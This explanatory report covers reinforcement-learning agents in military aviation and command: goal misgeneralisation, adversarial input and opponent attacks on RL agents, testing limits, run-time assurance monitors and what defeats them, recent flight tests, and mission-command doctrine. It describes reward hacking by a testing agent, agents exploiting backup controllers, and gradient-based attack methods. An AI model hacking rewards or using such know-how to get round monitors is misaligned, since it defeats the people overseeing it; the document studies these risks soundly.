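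In the 2021 study, goal misgeneralisation became less likely as more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could handle coins placed anywhere. Fairly modest variation can therefore be enough, provided the designers know which feature to vary.

In an invented military example, designers want a drone to destroy mobile missile launchers. The drone earns 1 point for hitting a launcher and loses 5 for hitting anything else. In every training scenario, the launcher's radar is on and nothing else on the map transmits, so the drone learns to find the transmitter and attack it. It scores almost perfectly in training. Then it faces an enemy that has switched off the launcher's radar, and the only transmitter in range is a weather radar at a civilian airfield.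 The drone avoids the air defences and hits the weather radar.

In the earlier airliner example, the designers forgot to include a penalty. Here the reward function included the penalty, but the drone was never in a training situation where attacking the transmitter would incur it.

One test with a silent launcher and a working weather radar would expose the fault, but no number of tests drawn from the training scenarios would. Even if the developers included a few such tests, they might miss the fault by looking only at the average score. If one test in a hundred contained the weather radar, a drone that always attacked the transmitter would average 0.94 points instead of 1, and the developers could mistake the difference for an ordinary error rate.

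### An enemy who exploits the policy

An enemy can also cause an agent to fail. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, attacked agents that commanded Blue forces in two StarCraft II scenarios, TigerClaw and one in which Blue defended a base modelled on Fort Irwin in California. At each step, the agent received a 256-by-256-pixel map image and a list of 287 numbers. It then told one group of units at a time either to do nothing or to attack one of nine areas of the map.

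The simulated attacker intercepted this information and altered it slightly before it reached the agent. It also had a full copy of the agent's network, so it could calculate which alterations would do the most harm. The method adds or subtracts a small amount $\varepsilon$ from each input:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $f(x)$ is the network's output, and $y$ is the order the network currently scores highest. The loss $L$ grows as the score for that order falls. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each value in $x$ increases the loss, and the attacker moves every value in the direction that increases it.

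Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many inputs. A much simpler network might multiply each of the 65,536 pixels by 0.001 and add up the results. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 0.1, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.026. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction shifts the total by about 6.6, or 256 times as much.

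In most of the tests, alterations of 0.05 or 0.08 caused a steep drop in the median reward over 100 battles. Dabholkar and colleagues found that 0.1 gave the best balance between doing damage and staying hard to see. At that level in TigerClaw, the final health of Blue's aviation units, which were critical to winning, fell to 2%, while Red's aviation units ended with 77%. Blue troops moved back and forth around one spot or headed for areas with no enemy. In the defensive scenario, they retreated to the bottom of the map instead of pursuing the attackers, and largely avoided contact.

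A person checking the map image would have trouble seeing the alterations. The odd orders would be easier to spot, but perhaps not in time, since an undisturbed Blue force destroyed most of Red in the first 100 steps of a battle. The kind of override that stops an aircraft from hitting the ground wouldn't block an order to march into an empty valley. Comparing the agent's input with a separately transmitted copy of the sensor data would detect the tampering, unless the enemy had altered both.

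One agent, trained with A3C on TigerClaw, resisted the attack, but it scored much lower than the agent trained with PPO even when nobody interfered. Dabholkar and colleagues then stopped training a PPO agent early, when its score was about the same as the A3C agent's, and it was similarly resistant. Both gave nearly the same orders whether or not the attacker had altered the data. This robustness is of little use to a commander, because an agent that hardly reacts to false information may not react to true information either.

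The attacker in this study had the great advantage of a copy of the network and control over its data at every step. The effects of small alterations also varied from battle to battle. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reviews several attacks that need less access or control. Lin and colleagues interfered only at critical decisions and found that timing mattered as much as the size of the alteration. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the target agent's next actions, so they could attack without access to the agent's network.

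Gleave and colleagues developed what may be the most relevant attack for air combat, and it involves no tampering with data. They trained an opponent whose behaviour made the victim play badly, and it worked even on victims trained by self-play. An enemy pilot could do the equivalent by flying in a way that no agent in the training league ever flew.

Existing defences are incomplete. Dabholkar and colleagues recommend detecting altered inputs and including attacks in training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that researchers now train attackers by reinforcement learning, so that the attack adapts to its target. In 2023 Korkmaz found that even the best hardened agents for Atari games were still vulnerable to changes in their inputs along certain directions, which did not depend on the particular policy. An attacker who knew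 those directions might not need a copy of the network. These results come from games, and how well hardening would protect a combat agent is still unknown.

### What testing finds and what it misses

Before anyone relies on the agent, testing can find faults that occur often and affect something the testers are looking at. Watching a few recorded battles would have revealed the agents that let enemy shields regrow, or those that ran off the map.

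Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested a factory robot's collision avoidance in simulation. The team trained a simulated worker to walk in ways that would make the robot hit him. The better version of their method caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it tended to find similar collisions repeatedly. In the six set-ups where the robot also had a laser scanner, no method found all nine types of collision the team had identified.

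The testing agent also hacked its own reward. Huck and colleagues first rewarded it at every step for being close to the moving robot, and much more for a collision. The agent learned to make the worker step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run. So when a search finds nothing, the robot may be safe, or the agent may have learned to do something other than look for danger.

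Testing can easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails in one fight out of 10,000, a thousand independent test fights would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and it would take about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can run that many in simulation, but they would still have to recognise the failure, because the program doesn't stop with an error message when the agent picks a wrong target or makes a needless sacrifice. More fights also wouldn't help if the simulator never produced the dangerous situation or treated an impossible manoeuvre as a success.

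Failure rates from random tests understate the risk when an enemy is trying to cause the failure. Suppose an agent flies into the ground in one fight out of a million, when the opponent happens to make a particular sequence of turns. The agent looks extremely reliable, but an opponent who learns that sequence can use it in every fight. Such behaviour can stay hidden from an agent's usual opponents, as the trained evader's tight circles did.

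Developers can respond by training new opponents against the finished agent, much as Gleave and colleagues did, and by varying the terrain, forces and locations. Goecks and colleagues recommend such variety but consider how much is enough an open question. If a new opponent finds a weakness, developers can retrain the agent to remove it, but this changes the agent's policy, so the earlier test results no longer show how it will behave.

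## What happens when trained agents leave the simulator

Tests in simulation reveal only the faults that the simulator can produce. A real aircraft differs from the simulated one in many small ways, and a real flight can't be restarted after a crash. Developers prepare the agent for these differences and add simpler systems, and usually a pilot, that can override it.

### How the aircraft differs from its model

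A flight model estimates how an aircraft will respond to its controls. Suppose that in the model an F-16 turns at 15 degrees per second, but the real aircraft, loaded with fuel and missiles, turns 5% more slowly. After 24 seconds, the simulated aircraft has completed a full circle and the real one is 18 degrees short. The agent observes its heading and can correct small errors, but it can't exceed the real aircraft's maximum turn rate. Training will have favoured tactics that used all the performance available in the simulator.

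Delay causes a different problem, because measurements take time to reach the agent and control surfaces take time to move. If the aircraft's nose is swinging at 20 degrees per second, it moves another 2 degrees in a tenth of a second. That would have been enough to lose a perfectly aimed shot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the damage cone extended one degree to either side of the nose. With the same delay, an agent that makes fifty decisions a second makes five before it can observe the effect of the first. If it trained without delay, it may keep adding control input, overshoot, and then overshoot again in the other direction.

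Many simulators also supply the enemy's exact position, which no radar does. At a range of 60 kilometres, an error of half a degree in direction puts the target about 520 metres to one side. Speed is harder still to measure. If software estimates it from two positions taken $\Delta t$ apart, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, the typical error in speed is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}.$$

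With position errors of 50 metres and one second between measurements, the error in estimated velocity is 71 metres per second. Waiting ten seconds reduces it to 7, but the estimate then describes the target's average motion over those ten seconds, and the target may have turned since.

Some information goes missing altogether when an enemy leaves the radar's field of view or a data link fails. The software then has to fill the empty input with some value. If it uses zero, a network that never trained with missing data may respond as though the enemy were at zero distance.

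Agents do nearly all their learning in simulation, and engineers use real flights mainly to check the result. Real crashes destroy aircraft and can kill people, and training requires too many fights to fly for real. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, flew tens of thousands of simulated fights in a single training run. If one real flight allowed ten fights, 20,000 fights would take 2,000 flights.

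### Preparing the agent for the difference

One remedy is to vary the simulator during training, which researchers call domain randomisation. Before each fight, the program draws a new set of conditions $\xi$, such as drag, delay and sensor noise, from a range $p(\xi)$ that the designers choose. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big].$$

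The range of control delays used in training affects which tactic the agent learns. In an invented example, a precise attack scores 10 points if the delay is under 60 milliseconds and loses 10 if it is longer, while a cautious attack always scores 4. If training varies the delay evenly between 0 and 100 milliseconds, the precise attack averages $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, so the agent learns the cautious one. On an aircraft with a delay of 30 milliseconds, it then scores 6 points fewer in every fight than it would with the precise attack. An agent trained only on delays below 50 milliseconds would learn the precise attack, which would fail on an aircraft with a delay of 80 milliseconds.

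An agent that can work out the delay does better than one that always attacks the same way. If its observation includes its last few commands and how the aircraft responded, it can use the precise attack when the delay is short and the cautious one when it is long, for an average of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$. But randomisation only prepares the agent for differences that someone thought to vary. If every simulated radar loses its target at random, the agent is still unprepared for a real one that loses it mostly during turns.

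Engineers can also use recorded flights to correct the simulator. They look for the settings that make its predictions $f_\xi$ match what the aircraft did:

$$\min_\xi \sum_t \big\lVert s_{t+1} - f_\xi(s_t, a_t) \big\rVert^2.$$

The engineers then retrain the agent in the corrected simulator. They can learn little about violent turns from data recorded in gentle ones, and retraining may well push the agent towards violent turns if the simulator overstates how well they work. So the engineers have to fly the new policy, record it, correct the simulator again and repeat. Training the policy directly on the recordings avoids the simulator's errors, but it has the same gaps in coverage and far less data.

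Each round of retraining also produces a policy that nobody has flown. Shield AI, a US company that makes the flight autonomy software Hivemind, expects the Air Force to eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. One night may be long enough to repeat a large set of simulated tests but not a hundred flights, so engineers would need some way to show that an update had changed only what they meant to change.

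As a precaution, developers usually move from simulation to real flight in small steps. The US Navy tried an intermediate step on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, according to *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026). Hivemind controlled two real BQM-177A target drones, while the other aircraft were simulated. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reports that a virtual F/A-18 directed the drones to defend patrol locations against two simulated adversaries. Such a test involves real aerodynamics and control delays without the risk of colliding with the enemy. However, the engineers choose how precise the enemy's position data is, so the test does little to check how the software copes with a real radar.

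### Limits around the policy

The simplest limit blocks forbidden actions. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it isn't. The software then uses

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, m(s,a')}.$$

Suppose an aircraft is near the ground and its policy gives a dive a probability of 0.6, a level turn 0.3 and a climb 0.1. Blocking the dive rescales the turn to 0.75 and the climb to 0.25. Blocking works well when the agent chooses from a short list of commands. It works less well when the agent moves the stick directly, because hardly any single movement is dangerous on its own. It can also come too late, since an aircraft already diving too steeply will hit the ground whatever it does next.

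In run-time assurance, the learned policy flies the aircraft while a separate monitor compares the aircraft's state with a boundary. When the aircraft reaches the boundary, a simple backup controller takes over. Another rule determines when the policy regains control.

For example, suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres over flat ground. It is diving at speed $V$ and angle $\theta$. The backup controller needs a time $t_r$ to respond, then pulls up along an arc with acceleration $a$. The height lost is

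$$\Delta h = V t_r \sin\theta + \frac{V^2}{a}\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of four times gravity, loses about 276 metres of altitude recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 905 metres from a 60-degree dive. The monitor therefore has to intervene at roughly 580 metres for the shallower dive and 1,200 metres for the steeper one. A fixed alarm at 600 metres would be too late for the steeper dive.

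This arrangement allows a safety proof that doesn't depend on the neural network. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the aircraft above the floor from there. If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor lets the policy act only when the next state will also be recoverable, the aircraft remains recoverable at every step, whatever the policy does. Instead of verifying every response of the network, engineers verify the monitor and the backup controller, which may amount to a few pages of equations.

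The proof depends on the numbers. If the aircraft can pull only three times gravity instead of four, the 60-degree recovery takes about 1,170 metres and the aircraft ends up 35 metres above the ground. Designers can add a margin, but a larger margin leaves the agent less airspace to fight in.

If the backup controller returns control to the policy as soon as the aircraft crosses back over the boundary, the policy may dive again for the same reason as before, and control will pass back and forth between them. To prevent this, designers can require the aircraft to be well above the boundary and climbing with its wings level before the policy resumes control. They should also train the policy from such positions, or it will resume in a situation it has never encountered. If the training simulator includes the backup controller but the reward function doesn't penalize takeovers, the agent may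 learn to dive at full speed and rely on the backup to pull up.

Preventing a collision between aircraft is harder than preventing one with the ground, because the safety limit depends on what the other pilot might do. Test crews follow agreed rules, but an enemy who knew about the limit could fly straight at the agent to trigger its avoidance manoeuvre and make it break off an attack.

A safety pilot can respond to events that no rule covers, such as a light aircraft straying into the test area, but people react slowly. If two fighters approach each other at a combined 1,500 feet per second and the pilot needs one second to notice a problem and take over, they will be 1,500 feet closer by then. Falco, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent in simulation. A safety pilot who waited to see whether a pass like that went wrong would intervene too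 late, so the test also needs a minimum distance that software or the other crew enforces much earlier.

### What a monitor can check

A monitor needs something that it can measure and a value to compare it with. Some military limits meet that condition and others don't.

| Limit | What the monitor compares | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Height, speed and dive angle | A wrong altitude reading or terrain map |
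| Separation | Distance and closing speed | An aircraft that the sensors miss |
| Edge of the permitted area | Position and heading | False navigation signals |
| Permission to fire | Whether a valid approval has arrived | An approval based on wrong information |
| Type of target | Sensor data against known examples | Decoys and unfamiliar objects |
| Purpose of the attack | No direct measurement exists | |

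Target type is a borderline case because the monitor gets a probability instead of a reading, and may need another neural network to calculate that probability. The second network could fail in the same ways as the one it is meant to check.

An attack can lose its purpose without any change in the aircraft or the target. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a bridge so that a tank column can't cross. An hour later the column turns back. The bridge, the coordinates, the weapon and the approval are unchanged, but the reason for the attack is gone. Designers could add a check that tanks are still within ten kilometres, but only if they had foreseen this change, and the check would still pass if a different column were there. Designers can also build caps on cost into the objective, but these restrict how the agent pursues an aim and don't establish that the aim still makes sense.

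### The X-62A

The first well-known fighter flights by trained agents took place under Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that the AlphaDogfight Trials prepared for. They used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 converted for experiments. In September 2023 it flew fully autonomously in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot in its cockpit as a failsafe, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

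DARPA (2026) says the X-62A flights proved that an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter in a dogfight, but it doesn't give a score for how well the agent fought or name the training method. The method was probably reinforcement learning, since an RL agent won the competition that preceded the programme, but that win doesn't establish what software flew three years later. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes mock dogfights within visual range between AI-flown and crewed aircraft as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

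### Centaur on the Gripen E

The German company Helsing says it trained its agent Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning (Helsing, 2025), and Osborne's *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* also describes training by reinforcement. Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur on a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency.

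The third flight, on 3 June, was the combat test. Saab (2025) set Centaur against a real Gripen D in a series of engagements beyond visual range, using sensor data to track the target. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire its simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Saab varied the starting distances and speeds, which tested whether the Centaur agent had learned more than one opening. It also switched off the data from the command system. According to The War Zone, an airborne radar aircraft had been supplying both fighters with extra targeting data, so the cutoff tested how Centaur performed with less information. Saab hasn't published how much Centaur's performance changed without the data, or who won the engagements.

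Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in very complex missions. Marcus Wandt, the Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, said that a human pilot could no longer count on winning against an opponent with AI. Both companies were promoting the product, and three flights are too few to confirm either claim, since an agent that failed on half its flights would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

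Helsing's claim that Centaur gains decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours is easier to believe, but less significant than it seems. Thirty years in a day would mean simulating about 11,000 hours of flight in every hour of computing, which is possible with many simulators running in parallel. But if they all had the same wrong control delay, the agent would spend all thirty years practising with it.

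### VENOM

The X-62A is a single experimental aircraft. On 16 July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent had begun flying a standard F-16 with added equipment at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA converted under the VENOM project.

The added equipment connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. This helps safety because the ordinary flight software remains available, and it lets engineers replace an agent without rebuilding the aircraft. A pilot stays on board and can move between human and AI control with a switch, but the switch only helps if the pilot uses it in time.

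This was more a milestone for the test equipment than for the agent. DARPA reports no opponent or combat result, and doesn't say how it trained the agent. The flights now serve a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which is meant to lead to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. The name doesn't necessarily mean that the programme uses reinforcement learning. AIR's manager, Patrick Highland, described the move from one aircraft to several as a "planned evolution" in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. His predecessor, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of war.

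### Drones in formation

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The jets have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so safety depends more on the software limits and the remote operator. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury is one of the two CCA types. Shield AI's Hivemind software completed all the planned test points on its first flight of the Fury, over the Mojave Desert, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026).

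In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad instructions and the onboard software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Then, on 26 October, Hivemind flew more than one CCA at once. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes Shield AI's claim that the aircraft could "fly in formation and execute collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics".

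UA.News, relaying Defense News, says that Shield AI disclosed neither the number nor the type of aircraft. *FQ-44A Fury*, a Greek report (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), says that two Furies flew over the Nevada Test and Training Range, following general directions from an operator on the ground. Two is plausible, but the evidence for that number is weaker than the evidence for the date.

None of these accounts explains how Shield AI produced the behaviour. It might come from RL, hand-written rules or a mixture, with rules holding the formation and a learned policy choosing when to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* calls the programme's flights semi-autonomous, a term that describes how people and software divide the work but doesn't specify the training method.

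Coordinated flight is not evidence of emergent coordination, because a programmer can script it. The script can tell one aircraft to stay 500 metres behind the other and to its left. It can also make one aircraft fire and turn away while the other moves up, a sequence that pilots could describe in advance. To show that the coordination was emergent, Shield AI would have to disclose what it rewarded and which roles or positions it supplied. It could also run the position-shifting test that US Army researchers used on simulated pursuers.

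Claims about larger groups need their own evidence. In August 2024, Hivemind flew two Kratos Firejet drones that communicated with each other in flight. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said the algorithms would work with 4, 8, 16 or 32 aircraft and that only budget and test objectives had limited the number to two. The software may well accept 32 aircraft, but they might not perform as well. The drones that Llanes and colleagues trained to slip past defenders, for example, did worse in larger teams.

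For the next, larger test, the Air Force has sent four CCAs (two YFQ-44As and two of the other type) to Florida for an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. They are to practise with crewed fighters in a broader scenario. Both types have also launched real air-to-air missiles, but that doesn't show that the software chose the targets.

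### Saab's own agents

In November 2026 Saab announced that its own agents, separate from Helsing's Centaur, had controlled the Gripen E in flight in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents use "various AI techniques" and learn in simulation as software evaluates their actions against defined objectives. This fits reinforcement learning, but Saab doesn't use the term, and "various" suggests a mixture of methods.

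Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told FlightGlobal that the company trains its agents in detailed simulations, then tests them in difficult conditions that include jamming, and installs them on the aircraft only once they have performed well. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, which relays his account, also says that an agent practised suppressing enemy air defences.

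Saab says the flights validated its agents' abilities under real conditions. It hasn't published the number of engagements, the results or how often a pilot intervened, so outsiders can't tell how much of the simulated performance carried over to real flight. Its figures for simulated experience don't help with this, and they are hard to reconcile. Halldale reports millions of flight hours, while UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects* reports Nilsson as saying that a one-hour simulated training flight could yield the equivalent of a billion hours of human flying, or about 114,000 years.

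Nilsson said the aim was to turn successful flights into a reliable capability, and that Saab needed to understand how the agents behave under uncertainty, pressure and changing context. Even so, the company expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

### Scout AI and delegation by language model

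Scout AI, a US start-up, demonstrated a very different system in 2026 at a closed military test in central California. Jacobs describes it in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, drawing on reporting by Wired. Someone typed a command into the company's Fury Orchestrator software (unrelated to the Fury aircraft). An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and its drones. These smaller models sent their own commands to the software that drove and flew the machines.

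The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. One drone found an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge. No human intervened during the attack.

The machines worked together because the designers had a larger model give them tasks. Scout AI started from general-purpose models like those behind chatbots and retrained them for planning and perception. Jacobs doesn't say whether the retraining used RL, and nothing in the account suggests that the agents discovered their tactics by fighting opponents in a simulator, as Centaur did. The demonstration showed that the system could carry out a plan, but it didn't show that the system could win an engagement, because the truck didn't fight back.

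A system of this kind may be easier to direct than an RL agent, because an operator can give it a new aim in words without designing a new reward function. It may also start with some general knowledge, such as what an airliner is. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably when civilian versions sometimes fail at simpler tasks, such as online shopping. Scout AI says its software follows defined rules of engagement and estimates that the software needs at least another year of development. Monitors on the drones could check their altitude and whether an approval to detonate had arrived. But if the large model chose the wrong truck, the smaller models would receive the mistake as a valid order, and these checks would pass.

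## Command when the agent chooses the means

Armies already let subordinates choose the means under the doctrine of mission command. Commanders describe the result they want and leave the execution to people nearer the action, who can adapt when things change. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, argued in 2015 that the doctrine doesn't suit learned agents well, even though they also receive an aim and work out how to achieve it. His *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* draws on a paper he wrote with Kareem Ayoub.

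### Goals that commanders discover late

Payne expects AI to reduce senior officers' control, whereas the usual complaint about technology and mission command is that it gives them too much. Satellite links let a general watch a platoon and interfere, though Payne doubts that this happens often, since senior commanders have little attention to spare. An AI agent may act too quickly for its commander to control, and every message to headquarters takes time, may arrive distorted and gives the enemy something to attack. The agent therefore gets its goals and rules of engagement in advance, and the commander has little chance to correct how it carries them out.

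His deeper objection is that commanders often don't know their goals in advance. "Victory" doesn't specify how hard to fight, what losses to accept or how much violence the aim is worth, and people may learn the answers only as events unfold.

In the earlier dogfight example, a low penalty for losing an aircraft favoured a head-on attack and a high penalty favoured a patient approach. Suppose a commander with plenty of aircraft accepts a low penalty, and the designers train an agent that attacks head-on. Two weeks into the war, half the fleet is gone. The commander would now set a much higher penalty, but the agent's policy is frozen, so it still attacks head-on. A squadron leader who had heard about the losses might have started flying more carefully without an order.

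Designers can train one agent on several priorities and let commanders switch between them, as Möbius and colleagues did. But commanders can switch only to priorities included in the training, and Payne argues that war produces others.

An agent could also ask a person before it acts. Payne accepts this where there is time, because losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. He thinks pausing is a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines react just as fast.

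He still opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that adversaries are unlikely to cooperate and that the technology changes too fast for states to agree on enforceable definitions. These are reasons to doubt that a ban would work, but they don't resolve his own objection about intent. States have agreed on rules for some weapons, including blinding lasers (A News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). But autonomy is harder to define than a laser, because a software update could remove the need for human approval from a drone without changing how it looks.

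### What a lieutenant has that the agent lacks

A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge knows without being told that a school bus on it matters, and that her general would rather leave the bridge standing than start a war with a neutral country. An RL combat agent can take such things into account only if its training covered them.

The lieutenant can also query the order. Engineers can give an agent a similar ability, and a simple model shows when it should use it. Suppose the drone in the earlier launcher example, which gains 1 point for a launcher and loses 5 for anything else, puts the probability that its target is a launcher at $p$. Attacking at once is worth $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$. If the drone asks, an operator identifies the target correctly, but a real launcher is still there when the answer arrives only with probability $s$. Asking is therefore worth $sp$, and it is the better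 choice when

$$p < \frac{5}{6 - s}.$$

If four in five launchers stay in place, the drone should ask before attacking unless its confidence is above 96%. If only one in five stays, that threshold falls to 86%. The drone should therefore accept more mistakes when the enemy moves faster, which illustrates Payne's conflict between speed and control.

The model depends on $p$ being accurate. But that drone had learned to treat every transmitter as a launcher (a case of goal misgeneralisation), so it might assign a 99% probability to a civilian weather radar being a launcher and attack without asking. A lieutenant can also be confidently wrong, but she might notice that a civilian airfield is an odd place for a launcher.

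Payne later proposed a rule that a "warbot" should understand his intentions and work creatively to achieve them. In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's *I, Warbot*, Salisbury (2021) interprets this as a duty to check back with the commander while keeping some freedom to adapt. Payne acknowledges the tension between checking back and adapting. Salisbury concludes that militaries should use AI for tactics and not for strategy. That distinction is of limited help here, because choosing which transmitter to hit is a tactical decision, but hitting a civilian airfield could have strategic consequences.

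A soldier can refuse an order to shoot prisoners even if nobody foresaw it, and that ability is hard to reproduce in software. Designers can block forbidden actions, but only the ones they thought to describe, and an engineer can remove the block. On the other hand, soldiers sometimes disobey lawful orders out of fear or anger, which a trained policy doesn't feel.

A court can also hold the lieutenant to account, whereas punishing a neural network would achieve nothing. The UN holds that responsibility stays with states and the people involved in decisions about using these weapons, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) likewise argues that commanders should remain responsible for decisions that AI has influenced. But a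 commander who must answer for an attack may have been unable to foresee it if the agent's tactic first appeared in battle, and the designer who left airliners out of the reward function may never have met the commander.

### People and scripts misread orders too

Real units misread their commanders, unlike the ideal subordinate used for comparison so far. At Balaclava in 1854, the British Light Brigade charged the wrong guns because of an ambiguous order.

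Hand-written software has a similar problem. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, recounts his reasons. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Other military software had become reliable because people repaired it in the field, and programmers even travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. These objections don't depend on machine learning, so replacing a learned policy with a script wouldn't remove them.

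Testers can also run far more tests on a learned policy than on a human unit. If a battalion completes 20 exercises without misreading its orders, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For a learned policy, 30,000 simulated missions without an error would lower that limit to about one in 10,000, at least for missions like the simulated ones. Soldiers may also forget their training or be promoted out of the unit between the test and the war, a problem a learned policy doesn't have.

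Copies of a policy are also more likely than human pilots to make the same error at the same time. If each of 100 pilots misreads an order 1% of the time, independently of the others, then on average one pilot gets it wrong and 99 can compensate. If 100 aircraft fly the same policy and face the same unfamiliar situation, they may all get it wrong together in one battle out of a hundred. The average error rate is 1% in both cases, but a commander can recover more easily from losing one aircraft than from losing a hundred. A high test score can therefore justify using a few copies of a policy without justifying a whole fleet.

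### RAND's advice to start small

Payne was concerned mainly with weapons. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) considered a more ambitious use, operational-level command and control, where a long process with many steps leads to a few decisions with large consequences. Their report for the research organisation RAND Corporation, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, found several obstacles.

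The Pentagon lacks specialists in reinforcement learning and struggles to keep them, because the field is competitive and pays well. Larger applications also need more training data than the Pentagon may be able to supply. Self-play can generate more simulated campaigns, but it can't make them resemble a real war. Running them also takes time. If one run of a campaign simulator takes an hour and training needs a million runs, a single computer would take 114 years and a thousand computers about six weeks. The designers would have to start again whenever they changed the reward function.

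People are also reluctant to trust decisions they can't follow. Bunch and colleagues think this may restrict RL to processes that humans already perform, because nobody could reasonably evaluate anything larger. That would exclude some of the uses where an agent might help most, such as making plans too complex for a staff to work out. The broader the task, the harder it is to define the training precisely. Payne attributes this to commanders not yet knowing what they want, and Bunch and colleagues add that commanders would find their goals difficult to express even if they knew them.

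They found many published remedies for single problems, but none that would solve all the problems likely to arise together in a broad military application. They recommend starting with narrow AI on smaller problems, which is less risky and could help train broader systems later.

This advice is a judgment about risk from 2024 rather than an experimental result, and faster computers may have eased the data problem since then. It still fits the record well, because the flight tests have involved narrow tasks such as a dogfight or a single engagement beyond visual range. Agents that succeed at narrow tasks may not work well together. In Black's wargame, a hierarchy of commanders, managers and operators lost badly to a simple script, although some of its parts had done well by themselves.

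### When there is no time to ask

The best argument for letting an agent choose the means is that sometimes no person can. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 15 seconds. A drone behind enemy lines may lose its link for an hour. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue that swarms in which each member makes its own decisions respond faster than centrally controlled ones. They also expect that with AI planning, objectives will change with the situation instead of staying fixed. A frozen policy doesn't adapt to a changed objective by itself, since it continues to apply what it learned from the old one.

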